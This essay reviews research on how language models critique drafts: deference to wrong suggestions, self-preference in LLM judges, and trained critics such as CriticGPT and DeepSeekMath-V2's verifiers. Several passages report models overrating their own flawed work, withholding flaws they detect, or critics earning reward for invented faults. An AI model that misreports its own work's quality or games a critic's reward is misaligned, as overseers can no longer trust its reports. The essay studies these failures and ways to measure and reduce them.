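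*Pigeonholing* (Nam, Chidambaram and colleagues, 2026) put wrong answers either in the user's message, as a suggestion, or in the model's earlier replies, and then had the model answer the question in a new reply. On 43 geometry problems, the accuracy of GPT-4.1, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 2.5 Pro dropped by an average of 39 percent when the user suggested the wrong answer and 37 percent when it appeared to be the model's own. In coding, the drops were 45 percent with the user's wrong suggestions and 36 percent with the model's own earlier mistakes. Models tend to defer to users, so moving an error into the user's message can replace one bias with another.

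In both of these studies, the reply containing the error was already complete. Text the model hadn't written did about as much harm in the model's turn as in the user's, or did little harm in either. So Tsui's much larger effect may come mostly from models failing to interrupt themselves mid-reply. The tasks and models differ too much to settle this, but the question matters in practice because a user who asks for a review has already given the model a new turn.

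### Reviewing in a fresh session

A user can copy the draft into a new conversation and ask the same model to review it. The model then receives the draft as the user's text, without the discussion that produced it.

*Cross-Context Review* (Song, 2026) compared this with review in the original session. Claude Opus 4.6 produced 30 pieces of code, technical documents and presentation scripts, and five errors were then planted in each. The same model reviewed them under four conditions, with up to three runs of each. The table gives the results in percent. F1 combines the first two columns into one score that is high only if both are.

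| Review | Planted errors found | Objections matching a planted error | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fresh session, draft only | 27.1 | 31.5 | 28.6 |
| Fresh session, draft and original request | 21.8 | 27.4 | 23.8 |
| Original session, first review | 28.3 | 26.2 | 27.1 |
| Original session, second review | 22.7 | 21.0 | 21.7 |

The fresh session was clearly better than a second review in the original session. Its lead over a single review in the original session was only 1.5 points and could easily be chance (p = 0.26). It found slightly fewer of the planted errors and made fewer other objections. Some of those objections may have been right, but the scoring counted only planted errors.

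The first version of the paper also reported a clear advantage over a single review, but that result came from the first of the three runs. Song later found that one run of original-session reviews might not be genuine model output, because 92 percent of its findings appeared word for word in the script that had saved them. With that run included, the advantage would be statistically significant. The model also reviewed the Korean drafts in Korean in the original session but in English in the fresh session that had only the draft. The scoring compared objections with Korean descriptions of the errors, which may have put the English reviews at a disadvantage.

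So a second review works better in a fresh session, but a fresh session doesn't make up for a weak critic. Every kind of review in this experiment missed more than 70 percent of the planted errors.

A fresh session also leaves the draft in view, and Cheng and colleagues showed that a wrong draft can mislead even a model that has rejected it. In one of their remedies, the model outlined a strategy before seeing the draft, then kept only the draft's correct and useful steps. On difficult science questions, this raised GPT-OSS-20B's accuracy from 16.9 to 43.7 percent, close to the 47.0 percent it reached with no draft. A reviewer of the screening paragraph could likewise work out the chance of illness from the test's error rates before reading the draft's answer of 90 percent.

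A different model can also review the draft. Song (2026), in *When Does a Second Model Help?*, had models from OpenAI and Google review the same 30 drafts. Two fresh reviews by Opus together found 42.7 percent of the planted errors, while one by Opus and one by another model found 56.7 percent. The models caught partly different errors, which would explain the gain. But the mixed pair wasn't significantly better than two reviews by OpenAI's GPT-5.4, so the second model may have helped because it was a better reviewer rather than because it was different. Gemini 2.5 Flash, a smaller and cheaper model, did no better alone than Opus reviewing its own work.

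## Do models favour their own writing?

Pasting a draft into a fresh session removes the label marking it as the model's own, but the model may still recognise its style and rate it too highly as a result. Self-preference is a model's tendency to favour its own output more than the quality justifies, and self-recognition is its ability to tell that output from other text. Panickssery, Bowman and Feng (2024), in *LLM Evaluators Recognize and Favor Their Own Generations*, proposed that self-recognition causes self-preference.

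### Recognising and rating summaries

GPT-4, GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 each summarised 2,000 news articles, half from the XSUM dataset and half from CNN/DailyMail. Researchers then showed each model pairs of summaries of the same article, one its own and the other by a different model or a person, without saying who wrote them. In separate prompts, they asked the model which summary was better and which one it had written. They showed every pair in both orders and averaged the model's confidence.

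GPT-4 identified its own summary 73.5 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent by guessing. Llama 2 could reliably distinguish its summaries only from those written by people. All three models tested preferred their own summaries, most strongly when a person had written the alternative.

Panickssery and colleagues then fine-tuned GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 on 500 articles to recognise their own summaries. Both models passed 90 percent accuracy, and their preference for their own summaries rose roughly linearly with accuracy. The same relationship held for models fine-tuned on unrelated properties, such as length or the number of vowels. Judges slightly preferred the summaries from before the training, which is evidence against the possibility that training improved the summaries and the models recognised them by their quality.

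The paper notes that a correlation does not prove that models favour their own text because they recognise it. The recognition and preference prompts both ask for a choice between the same two texts, so training a model to pick its own summary in answer to one may carry over to the other. Swapping the authorship labels gave more direct evidence. On XSUM, GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 switched to whichever summary was labelled as their own. But there was no clear effect on CNN/DailyMail or with Llama 2, and a response to a label doesn't show that a model favours unlabelled text because it recognises it.

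The experiment also had no independent verdict on which summary in each pair was better, so some of the preference may have been deserved. The models were poor judges, too. When the two summaries swapped places, GPT-4 reversed its preference in 25 percent of cases, GPT-3.5 in 58 percent and Llama 2 in 89 percent.

### When a weak judge looks biased

Tasks with an answer key solve the first of these problems. In *Do LLM Evaluators Prefer Themselves for a Reason?*, Chen, Wei and colleagues (2025) had eleven models compare their own answers with those of seven others in mathematics, factual knowledge and programming. Models that solved more problems were also better judges, and most of their self-preference was justified. In mathematics, when only one of the two answers was right and Qwen2.5 72B chose its own, its own was right 97 percent of the time. But when its own answer was wrong and the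 other was right, it still chose its own 86 percent of the time.

That 86 percent comes only from problems that the judge failed to solve, so it may overstate the bias. A model that can't solve a problem is also likely to judge answers to it badly, whoever wrote them. Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026) set out to separate this weakness from self-preference in *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*

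They start by splitting a judge's overall bias into two parts. Let *a* be the share of comparisons in which the judge's own answer really is better. Let *m* be the average probability that it votes for its own answer in those cases, and *u* the average probability that it does so when its own answer is worse. Then

bias = (1 − *a*)*u* − *a*(1 − *m*).

Suppose a judge's own answer is better in 60 of 100 comparisons. The judge picks its own answer in 90% of those 60 (*m* = 0.9) and in 45% of the other 40 (*u* = 0.45). It therefore awards itself 54 deserved wins and 18 undeserved ones, for a total of 72 instead of 60. Its bias is the 18 undeserved wins minus the 6 deserved wins it missed, or 12 points. Self-preference can do harm only through *u*, so the control focuses on that rate.

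The control replaces the judge's worse answer with another model's worse answer to the same question. The judge compares each of them with the same better answer. If *s* is the probability that the judge votes for the worse answer, the paired difference is

*s*(judge's own worse answer) − *s*(another model's worse answer).

The right answer to the screening question is 8 percent. Suppose the judge answered 90 percent, a second model 80 percent and a third model 8 percent. When the judge compares each wrong answer with the third model's, it gives its own a probability of 0.55 and the second model's 0.50. It judges badly both times, but only 5 of the 55 percentage points depend on whose answer it was.

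Roytburg and colleagues applied this control to experiments from four earlier studies, using 16 models and nine datasets. Where there was no answer key, other models decided which answer was better. The table shows some of the results, with *u* as a percentage in the third column and the average paired difference in percentage points in the fourth.

| Judge | Test | Vote for own worse answer | Excess over another model's worse answer | Items |
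|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B | QuALITY (reading comprehension) | 30.0 | −6.5 | 2,259 |
| Llama 4 Scout | QuALITY | 35.3 | 6.5 | 2,146 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | AlpacaEval (open-ended requests) | 39.1 | 6.8 | 2,038 |
| Gemma 2 9B | AlpacaEval | 43.5 | 22.9 | 324 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | MMLU (factual questions) | 18.7 | −12.6 | 210 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | MMLU | 65.4 | 23.3 | 58 |
| Qwen2.5 72B | MATH500 (mathematics) | 54.1 | 20.0 | 20 |
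| GPT-4 | XSUM (news summaries) | 47.2 | −22.8 | 104 |

On QuALITY, Qwen2.5 7B voted for other models' wrong answers more often than for its own, so its 30 percent figure is not evidence of self-preference. More than half of Gemma 2 9B's apparent bias remained after the same comparison. Of the 54 combinations of judge and test, 28 still showed a significant preference for the judge's own wrong answers over other models' wrong answers, and 21 showed no preference or the reverse.

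The paper is inconsistent about what its headline figure of 89.6 percent means. The abstract reads as though this share of self-preference remained after the control, while the introduction and conclusion give it as the share that the control accounts for. The detailed results support the introduction and conclusion. The figure is the average relative reduction over the 50 combinations that don't involve news summaries. In those combinations, the average vote for the judge's own worse answer is 38.8 percent, which the control reduces to an excess of 4.8 points. Some reductions exceed 100 percent because the excess is negative. Capping them at 100 percent lowers the average to 85 percent.

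The control is imperfect because it guarantees only that both worse answers lost to the same better one. It replaced GPT-4's summaries with summaries by much newer models, including DeepSeek V3, which may have been better than GPT-4's even when they lost. That would explain the −22.8 without any bias by GPT-4 against itself. Large models also supply few cases because they make fewer mistakes, but more of their apparent bias tended to remain after the control. On the three tests with answer keys, Qwen2.5 72B still showed an excess of 10 to 20 points, while the 3B version stayed within 3 points of zero.

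### Newer judges

Pombal, Rei and Martins (2026), in *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models*, found a much larger effect in a stronger model. They had twelve models write programs and then judge which hidden tests each program would pass. GPT-5 was right in 97 percent of its verdicts, but it wrongly passed 38 percent of the tests that its own programs failed, compared with an average of 1.9 percent for unrelated models' programs. Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrongly passed 30 percent of its own failures and 17 percent of other models'. Qwen3 235B showed no such difference.

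GPT-5's mistakes may simply be harder to spot, so Pombal and colleagues also ran the comparison using only tests that both GPT-5 and one comparable model had failed. GPT-5 was still 5 to 12 times as likely to pass its own program as the other model's, depending on the comparison model. But two programs can fail the same test for different reasons. If GPT-5 misread a task when it wrote the program, it would probably misread the task again when judging, and the program would look right. It might also pass another model's program that contained the same misreading.

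Chae, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges*, had models judge selections that contained none of the models' own wording. Ten models, including Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5, each chose 20 items from a list of 200 one-sentence story ideas, and repeated this 30 times. All ten then rated every selection on a seven-point scale. The models' tastes differed enough that a simple program could correctly identify which of the ten had made a selection 51 percent of the time.

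With no names attached, seven of the ten models rated their own selections higher on average. Kimi K2.6 gave its own an extra 1.09 points, but nearly every other judge also ranked Kimi's selections among the best. The average self-preference was 0.003 points after adjusting for the quality of the selections and the strictness of each judge, and excluding two judges that put at least 81 percent of their ratings on two neighbouring scores.

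A bias returned when the prompt included a label saying who had made each selection. Ratings were 0.43 points higher for selections labelled "your own selection" than for those credited to "another language model", regardless of who had actually made them. Claude Opus 4.7 mainly raised the scores of selections labelled as its own, while GPT-5.5 mainly lowered those labelled as another model's. With research proposals, the same labels shifted overall scores by only about 0.2 points out of 10, and feasibility ratings moved slightly in the opposite direction. Khullar and colleagues had found that telling a model it wrote a piece of code made little difference. Labels may matter more for story ideas because there is no right answer to check against.

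### Attempts to reduce the bias

If recognition causes self-preference, a judge should favour its own text less when that text is disguised. Mahbub and Feng (2025), in *Mitigating Self-Preference by Authorship Obfuscation*, replaced two words in the judge's answer to a QuALITY question with synonyms. The five judges became less likely to recognise the answer as their own and less likely to choose it when it was wrong. The same replacements had much less effect on judges comparing two other models' answers, so damage to the text can't explain most of the change.

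Mahbub and Feng then tried to remove all difference in style by having the judge paraphrase its competitor's answer, but self-recognition and self-preference both increased. With both answers in its own style, the judge could still tell them apart by their content and chose the one it agreed with.

Giving both answers the same style worked better in another experiment. Chen, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond the Surface*, had DeepSeek V3 rewrite both answers in a lively style. They measured bias as the win rate a judge gave itself minus the win rate a panel of other models gave it. For the version of Llama 3.1 8B without chat training, this difference fell from 18.7 to 7.2 points. The measure doesn't separate self-preference from poor judging, so part of the drop may have nothing to do with authorship.

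Changing the judge's activations is a more direct method. In *Breaking the Mirror*, Barzdukas, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) looked for a direction in the activations of Llama 3.1 8B that separates biased votes from unbiased ones, then shifted the activations along it while the model compared news summaries. Three of the four versions reversed 97 percent of the model's unjustified votes for itself, but they also reversed 47 to 93 percent of its justified ones. Fine-tuning reversed 49 percent of the unjustified votes and 11 percent of the justified ones. A prompt warning the model about self-preference reversed none of the unjustified votes.

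The 97 percent is less impressive once the justified votes that get reversed are counted too. Suppose a judge votes for itself 100 times and 30 of those votes are unjustified. Even the best of the three versions would correct 29 of the 30 but wrongly reverse 33 of the 70 justified votes. Fine-tuning would correct about 15 and wrongly reverse about 8. A judge that always voted against itself would correct all 30, but it would be useless because it would also reverse all 70 justified votes.

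The evidence is mixed on whether reasoning before the verdict helps. Chen, Wei and colleagues reported that longer reasoning made judges less likely to choose their own wrong answers. Roytburg and colleagues repeated this with their control and found the benefit inconsistent. The excess for Qwen2.5 14B on MATH500 rose from −2.8 points without reasoning to 18.4 with it, while the excess for Llama 3.3 70B on MMLU fell from 23.3 points to 9.7. The excess was lower with reasoning in 11 of 15 comparisons, but the results with and without reasoning cover different numbers of items, so the differences may not be due to reasoning alone.

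Pombal and colleagues had Claude Sonnet 4.5 judge whether answers followed simple instructions. Reasoning raised its accuracy from 84 to 92 percent, but the remaining errors were more concentrated on its own answers. Without reasoning, it was about equally likely to pass a failed answer whether it or another model had written it, but with reasoning it was about 1.6 times as likely to pass its own.

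A panel of judges from different developers helped more in the programming test. GPT-5 alone was 20 times as likely to pass its own failures as those of unrelated models. When it voted with four other models, the panel was about 4 times as likely to pass GPT-5's failures as those of unrelated models. Some bias remained partly because different models make some of the same errors.

### Bias towards oneself or failure to see the error

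For most of the judges that Roytburg and colleagues tested, failure to see the error explains far more than self-preference does. On average, the judges would have given about 34 of the 39 points to another model's worse answer too, so hiding who wrote a draft can't remove those 34 points.

Favouritism accounts for only some of the remaining 5 points. A judge may also choose its own wrong answer because it still believes the conclusion. Roytburg and colleagues tested this by using only replacement answers that reached the same wrong result as the judge's, so only the reasoning and wording differed. Eight of the eleven judges no longer favoured themselves. The other three, Qwen2.5 32B, Qwen2.5 72B and Llama 3.3 70B, still did, by 8 to 13 points.

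Mahbub and Feng also found that wording affected larger models' choices. They paired the competitor's correct answer with an explanation written by the judge, and the judge's wrong answer with the competitor's explanation. The three larger models then became more likely to choose the correct answer, which contradicted their original choice. So they do seem to favour their own way of explaining things, sometimes strongly enough to reject their own answer.

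It is unknown how much each of the two causes contributes in the strongest current models. No one has run the same-answer control on GPT-5's programs, so its 38 percent could come mostly from repeating its own misreadings. Either way, the model passes errors in its own work that it would catch in most other work, but the right remedy depends on the cause. Rewording the 90 percent claim in the screening paragraph might help a judge that favours its own phrasing, but a judge that doesn't count the healthy people who test positive will approve the figure however it is worded.

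## Critics trained on summaries, code and proofs

When a model approves a wrong answer because it can't see the error, training it to criticise might help, but hiding the author's name won't. Such training needs a way to tell good criticism from bad. OpenAI trained a critic of summaries in 2022 by having it imitate people's criticisms, and a critic of code in 2024 by having people rate its criticisms. In 2025 DeepSeek trained a critic of mathematical proofs on experts' scores. With each method, the critic could do well without finding a real flaw.

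### Helping people find flaws in summaries

For the 2022 critic, Saunders and colleagues collected more than 6,000 questions that each called for a summary of one aspect of a story, encyclopedia entry or news article. Paid labelers criticised the model's summaries, and the model learned to reproduce their criticisms. This kind of training doesn't directly penalise false objections, because the target is whatever a labeler wrote.

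To test whether the critic was useful, the researchers asked labelers to list every flaw they could find in a summary. Half of them worked alone, and half also saw eight critiques from the model, which they could adopt with one click and then edit. The model had written some of the summaries, and a person had written the rest. Some of that person's summaries were honest, and others were meant to mislead, each with a flaw that was hard to spot.

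With the model's help, labelers found about 50 percent more flaws and took only slightly longer. Most of the additional flaws were minor, often something the summary had left out, but labelers also found more of the serious ones. They found at least one flaw in 78 percent of the model's own summaries with its help, compared with 54 percent when they worked alone.

A higher count proves little by itself, since a labeler might adopt a plausible but false objection. The misleading summaries provided a check, because the writer of each one had recorded the planted flaw and later judged whether the labelers had found it and whether their other objections were valid.

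| Misleading summaries | Labeler alone | Labeler with the model |
|---|---|---|
| Planted flaw found | 27% | 45% |
| Share of objections judged valid | 73% | 71% |
| Valid objections per summary | 0.62 | 0.96 |

The share of valid objections hardly changed, so the help didn't make labelers noticeably more gullible. But labelers made more objections in total, so the number of invalid ones rose from about 23 to about 39 per hundred summaries. Even with help, labelers missed more than half of the planted flaws.

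Larger models wrote summaries that were harder to fault. Labelers found no flaws in over 30 percent of the best model's summaries, compared with less than 15 percent of the weakest model's. The larger models were still better at critiquing their own summaries, so on this task the ability to critique improved faster with model size than the ability to write. Human critiques remained considerably more helpful than those of any model.

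### Flaws a model detects but doesn't state

The same model could also give just the probability that a summary contained a flaw. Saunders and colleagues wanted to know whether its criticisms expressed all the knowledge reflected in these probabilities. Criticisms and probabilities are hard to compare directly, so the researchers used each to choose between two summaries the model had written for the same question, then had people rate the choice.

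Picking one of the two summaries at random measures how well the model writes. Picking the one that the model rates less likely to be flawed measures how well it distinguishes good summaries from bad. A third method measures how well it states faults. The model criticises both summaries, a person grades how valid and serious each criticism is, and the summary with the milder criticism is picked. If picking by the model's ratings yields better summaries than picking by its criticisms, the model has some information about quality that its criticisms leave out. It might give the screening paragraph a high probability of being flawed but criticise it only for not naming the disease.

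Selecting summaries by the models' verdicts worked better than selecting them by the models' criticisms, and the gap was about the same in small and large models. The same was true of a puzzle about logical formulas. For six-digit addition and a reading test, however, selecting by criticisms worked better. Saunders and colleagues concluded that even large models may have relevant knowledge they don't articulate, but the gap depends on the task.

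The gap may not come entirely from flaws the model notices but doesn't state. The paper suggests that a model could recognise a particular labeler's style and guess that this person's summaries tend to attract criticism. Its verdict would then be informative even though it had no flaw to report. The comparison also favours the criticisms in one respect, because a person discards invalid ones before they affect the choice, while nobody corrects the verdicts.

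### Training a code critic on inserted bugs

A critic trained to imitate labelers is limited to critiques they would have written. In *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (2024) instead had people rate the critic's own critiques. Their critic, CriticGPT, is a version of GPT-4 that comments on answers containing Python code.

Critiques of ordinary code are difficult to rate because a rater may not be able to tell whether an obscure complaint is right, and may not notice a serious bug that every critique missed. McAleese and colleagues therefore had contractors insert subtle bugs into answers written by ChatGPT and describe each bug as if they had caught it while reviewing someone else's work. The contractors also checked that an existing critic missed each bug in at least one of three attempts. The researchers didn't enforce this rule strictly, but it made the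 bugs noticeably harder to find.

The same contractor then compared four unlabelled critiques of the altered code, three by models and one based on her own description. She rated each critique from 1 to 7 on whether it identified the inserted bug, whether it missed anything serious, whether it contained an invented or trivial problem, and how good it was overall. The overall ratings trained a reward model, which then guided CriticGPT's training.

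Two raters agreed more often about which critique was better when they had a description of a known bug to compare the critiques with. Critics trained without inserted bugs did much worse, even at finding naturally occurring bugs.

In one example from the paper, the task is to write a function that opens files only if they are inside a folder called "/safedir". ChatGPT's code checks whether the file's location begins with "/safedir". CriticGPT pointed out that folders with similar names, such as "/safedir2", would also pass, which is a real security hole. In the same critique, it objected that the function opens files only for reading, although the request didn't mention writing.

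CriticGPT caught many more inserted bugs than contractors who reviewed the code themselves. The contractors had a median of five years' Python experience, could run the code, and typically spent about 50 minutes on each answer. The paper attributes their poorer results mainly to shorter reviews, and also to unfamiliar libraries and difficult bugs. By a rough extrapolation, ordinary ChatGPT would have needed about 30 times as much initial training to match CriticGPT on inserted bugs.

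The advantage was smaller on natural bugs, which ChatGPT had made by itself. Raters preferred model critiques to the contractors' more than 80 percent of the time on inserted bugs, but preferred CriticGPT's only 63 percent of the time on natural ones. Most of the training data contained inserted bugs, and CriticGPT learned to leave out kinds of error that were rare among them. The natural bugs in the test were also a biased sample, because a person had already caught every one.

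### More comments, more false objections

CriticGPT was more likely to catch a bug when its critique made more claims, but longer critiques also contained more invented and trivial problems. McAleese and colleagues used a search to control this trade-off. The search makes the model start a comment by quoting a piece of the code, generates four continuations, keeps the two that the reward model scores highest, and makes the model start another comment on each. After four rounds, there are 28 candidate critiques. The search selects the one with the highest value of

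reward-model score + λ × number of comments,

where λ is a bonus that the researchers set.

Suppose one critique scores 3.0 with two comments and another scores 2.4 with four. If λ is 0.1, the totals are 3.2 and 2.8, so the short critique ranks higher. If λ is 0.5, the totals are 4.0 and 4.4, so the long one does. Raising λ therefore yields more thorough critiques with more false objections, without retraining the critic. McAleese and colleagues couldn't say which setting is best for producing training data. Finding out would require training a separate model with each.

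A person can improve on this trade-off. In another condition, contractors started from a form prefilled with CriticGPT's comments. They often deleted some of these comments and less often added their own. The resulting critiques were about as thorough as CriticGPT's but contained fewer invented and trivial problems. A contractor who would never have found a bug can still recognise many false claims, and deleting those leaves the real bugs on the list.

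Contractors working without the model made the fewest false objections, but their critiques were the least thorough. The editing made no visible difference to raters' overall preference. On natural bugs, they preferred the joint critiques to those by unaided contractors 60 percent of the time, about the same as the 63 percent for CriticGPT alone.

It is less clear how much the critiques improve people's judgment of the answers. CriticGPT reviewed answers from ChatGPT's training data that a first rater had called flawless. Most of them weren't about code. When CriticGPT reported a problem, a contractor checked the answer again using the critique. In 24 percent of these cases, the contractor agreed that CriticGPT had found a problem that substantially lowered the rating. Without critiques, second raters lowered the rating that much for only 6 percent of "flawless" answers.

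The two figures aren't directly comparable. The 24 percent covers only answers that CriticGPT objected to, and reading an objection may have made contractors harsher. In the other 76 percent, the objection was false or made little difference to the rating.

Critiques didn't significantly help contractors in a test with definite right answers. The contractors saw two solutions to a hard competition problem, only one of which passed the official tests, and had 20 minutes to choose between them without running code. The researchers had sampled ChatGPT many times to get solutions this hard to tell apart, but the critic had only one attempt at each and couldn't spot the bugs.

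McAleese and colleagues also found the reverse of the gap seen in summaries: a written criticism can expose an error that a bare verdict misses. They trained models to give only a verdict on whether someone had tampered with the code. In the tenth of cases where the best of these models was most confidently wrong, critics still described the inserted bug about 54 percent of the time.

### A second critic to check the first

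A mathematical proof can reach a true conclusion by invalid steps, so checking only its final answer can't show whether it is sound. *DeepSeekMath-V2* (Shao, Luo and colleagues, 2025) describes a critic that looks for faults in a proof without seeing a reference solution. Mathematicians scored proofs that a model had written, giving 1 to complete and rigorous proofs, 0.5 to those with sound logic but minor errors or omitted details, and 0 to fatally flawed ones.

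The critic, which the paper calls a verifier, lists the faults it has found and then gives its own score. If the experts' score is *s* and the verifier's is *s′*, its reward is

1 − |*s′* − *s*|,

provided the reply has the right format. A verifier that gives 0 to a proof worth 0.5 earns half the reward.

This rewards the verifier for its score, whatever reasons it gives. Suppose a proof divides by a quantity that could be zero, and the experts gave it 0. A verifier that also gives 0, but because of a nonexistent sign error in a different line, earns the full reward. It would learn to recognise bad proofs without learning to say what is wrong with them. An author who followed its advice would change a correct line and leave the division in place.

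Shao and colleagues closed this loophole with a second verifier. Experts rated a sample of the first verifier's reports on whether the faults existed and justified the score, and the second verifier learned to give the same ratings. If *m* is its rating of a report, from 0 to 1, the first verifier's new reward is

(1 − |*s′* − *s*|) × *m*.

The imaginary sign error now receives no reward, because *m* is 0. With the new reward, the average rating of the first verifier's reports rose from 0.85 to 0.96, and its proof scores stayed as accurate as before. The second verifier supplied both the ratings and the reward, so part of the increase may come from the first verifier fitting its reports to the second's scoring.

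The method depends on it being easier to check a reported fault than to find one. Shao and colleagues say that checking is easier, and that models learn to do it from less data. The people who worked with CriticGPT benefited from the same difference when they deleted its false comments.

### Rewarding a model for grading itself honestly

DeepSeek used the verifiers to train a generator of proofs. When the researchers asked an early version to write a proof and assess it in the same reply, it tended to declare the proof correct even when the separate verifier easily found flaws. They responded by making the assessment part of the reward. The generator writes a proof and then a report on it in the verifier's format, and receives

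0.76*s* + 0.24(1 − |*s′* − *s*|)*m*,

where *s* is now the verifier's score for the proof, *s′* is the generator's own score, and *m* is the rating of its report. The table works out some cases, assuming that reports with an accurate score get a rating of 1.

| Verifier's score for the proof | Generator's own score | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1.00 |
| 1 | 0 | 0.76 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.62 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 0.50 at most |
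| 0 | 0 | 0.24 |
| 0 | 1 | 0 |

A generator that can't solve a problem scores higher by reporting the failure. Failing on purpose has no advantage, since even a half-right proof with a worthless report scores 0.38. The generator's best strategy is to find and fix faults while it is still working, which also raises the proof's score.

The reward penalizes overrating a failed proof and underrating a sound one equally. If the generator could only score its proof 1 or 0, it would maximize its expected reward by choosing 1 whenever it thought the proof was more likely right than wrong. An honest full mark could therefore mean little more than 50 percent confidence. The prompt's instructions are more cautious. Under them, the generator should give full marks only after looking for issues and finding none, and they describe the worst possible response as a wrong solution presented as correct.

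The trained generator's grades for its own proofs were informative. Shao and colleagues tested it on 31 problems from the shortlist for the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad, the leading contest for school students. It made 32 separate attempts at each problem, revising each proof up to seven times or until it gave itself full marks. More revisions produced substantially better proofs, and the proofs it graded highest were much better than its average attempt. When it couldn't solve a problem, it typically identified the real gaps in its proof. The paper doesn't report how often the generator wrongly approved its own proofs before and after training, so the size of the improvement is unknown. DeepSeek's own verifier also scored the proofs in this test.

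Mathematicians graded the competition results. For the hardest problems, the generator started with 64 proofs and checked each one 64 times. It then revised the best proofs to fix the faults found in those checks, stopping when a proof passed all 64 checks or after 16 rounds. It solved five of the six problems from the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad, for 83.3 percent of the points. It solved four of six from the 2024 China Mathematical Olympiad and part of another, for 73.8 percent. Both are gold-medal scores. On the 2024 Putnam competition for undergraduates in North America, it scored 118 out of 120, while the best human entrant scored 90. Shao and colleagues didn't run the same search with a generator trained without the self-grading reward, so the results don't show how much that reward contributed.

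Passing 64 checks is strong evidence only if the checks can fail independently. If each check independently had a 10 percent chance of catching a certain flaw, all 64 would miss it about once in 850 times. But the same model performs every check, so if it can't detect the flaw at all, the 63 approvals after the first add no evidence.

The same problem could affect the training data. In the last two rounds of training, DeepSeek stopped using human scores and had the verifiers label new proofs automatically. A proof was labeled correct if repeated checks found no flaw that the second verifier confirmed. In quality checks, the labels agreed well with experts' judgments. Still, if the first verifier consistently missed a certain kind of flaw, proofs with that flaw would enter the next round's training data labeled as correct.

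### What a critic's reward should pay for

These systems suggest that a critic will invent faults if it is rewarded only for finding them, and will stop reporting them if it is rewarded only for agreeing. None of the three tested either extreme, but some of the evidence fits the first claim. DeepSeek's first reward scheme rewarded invented faults as much as real ones, and a larger bonus per comment made CriticGPT's critiques less accurate.

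Bug bounties, which pay outsiders for reporting security flaws, show what can happen when critics lose nothing by filing false reports. *Refute-or-Promote* (2026), a paper on finding software flaws with groups of AI agents, reports that the widely used program curl permanently closed its bounty after AI-generated submissions pushed the share of confirmed reports below 5 percent. False reports earn no bounty, but an AI can generate them at almost no cost, and maintainers have to spend time checking them.

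The second half of the rule rests more on arithmetic than on experiments. A critic rewarded only for correct verdicts should object only when it thinks a flaw is more likely than not, and a weak critic will rarely be that sure. The harm grows as drafts improve, because not objecting is then correct more often.

Several newer projects combine rewards for correct verdicts and useful advice. *Critique-RL* (2025) first trains a critic to tell right answers from wrong ones and then to give advice that leads to better revisions. When the researchers removed the reward for correct verdicts from the second stage, along with a term that kept the critic close to its earlier behaviour, the critic's verdicts became much less accurate. *Learning the Loop, Not Just the Page* (2026) compared the two rewards in training a critic of web pages. Using both worked better than using either alone, and which single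 reward worked better depended on the test.

Rewarding a critic based on the revision that follows leaves a loophole similar to DeepSeek's. A model may correct its answer after a vague or irrelevant critique, as GPT-3.5 did in the gift-bag problem after misidentifying its own mistake. *Weak Critics Make Strong Learners* (2026), which uses a weaker model's critiques to train a stronger one, therefore requires that the revised answer be correct and that the critique be relevant and useful as guidance.

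*ReCrit* (2026) scores each possible outcome when a model reconsiders its answer to a scientific question. The model earns 1 point for correcting a wrong answer and 0.6 for keeping a right one. It loses 1 point for changing a right answer to a wrong one and 0.1 for leaving a wrong answer wrong. The model from the earlier example keeps 90 percent of its right answers and fixes 30 percent of its wrong ones. If it starts with 80 right answers out of 100, it earns 39.8 points, while a model that never changes its answers earns 46. If both start with 50 right answers, the first earns 33.5 points and the second 25. The reward therefore favours leaving answers alone when most are already right and revising them when many are wrong.

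### Code reviewers in daily use

Software companies now use trained critics on a large scale. When a programmer proposes changes to a shared program, called a pull request, an automatic reviewer comments on them. *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2025) describes the reviewer in Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. By October 2025, this reviewer was handling more than 100,000 pull requests a day from outside OpenAI.

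OpenAI deliberately accepted a somewhat lower detection rate in exchange for fewer false alarms, because programmers stop using a reviewer that wastes their time. Trębacz and colleagues want each comment to have a positive expected value. If *p* is the probability that the comment is correct, *S* the cost that a correct comment saves, *V* the cost of checking it and *F* the additional damage from a false alarm, the value is

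*pS* − *V* − (1 − *p*)*F*.

This is positive when *p* is greater than (*V* + *F*) / (*S* + *F*). Suppose checking a comment takes 5 minutes and a false alarm wastes another 10. A bug warning that would save an hour is worth making if it has at least a 21 percent chance of being right, while a remark that would save only 6 minutes needs a 94 percent chance.

Trębacz and colleagues accept more false alarms from a critic used in training, since no programmer has to read them, and the automatic checks can use extra information about the task. They warn against using one critic for both purposes. A generator trained on feedback from an oversensitive critic may become overly cautious.

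The Codex reviewer and the Codex generator are the same model given different tasks, so the reviewer often examines code that its own model wrote. Programmers changed their code after 53 percent of its comments on human-written pull requests and 46 percent of its comments on those written entirely by Codex. In a separate test limited to bugs that people had already confirmed, the reviewer consistently found a larger share of the bugs in human code than in Codex code. This is consistent with a model being worse at criticising its own work, but the two kinds of code may also contain different kinds of bugs.

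The share of comments that lead to a change is only a rough guide to false objections, because a programmer may ignore a correct comment or act on a mistaken one. *SWE-PRBench* (2026) classifies comments more carefully. A comment is confirmed if a human reviewer raised the same issue, plausible if it is accurate and reasonable but no human reviewer raised it, and fabricated if it describes a bug or code that doesn't exist. Only fabricated comments are clearly false objections, so counting every unconfirmed comment as wrong will overstate the number of false objections.

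The lowest published rate of false objections comes from Anthropic's *Bringing Code Review to Claude Code*. Several agents search a pull request for bugs, and the system then tries to verify each finding before posting it. Anthropic's engineers marked less than 1 percent of the findings as incorrect. The share of pull requests that received substantive comments rose from 16 to 54 percent. The true rate of false objections is probably higher, because engineers may ignore a wrong comment without marking it.

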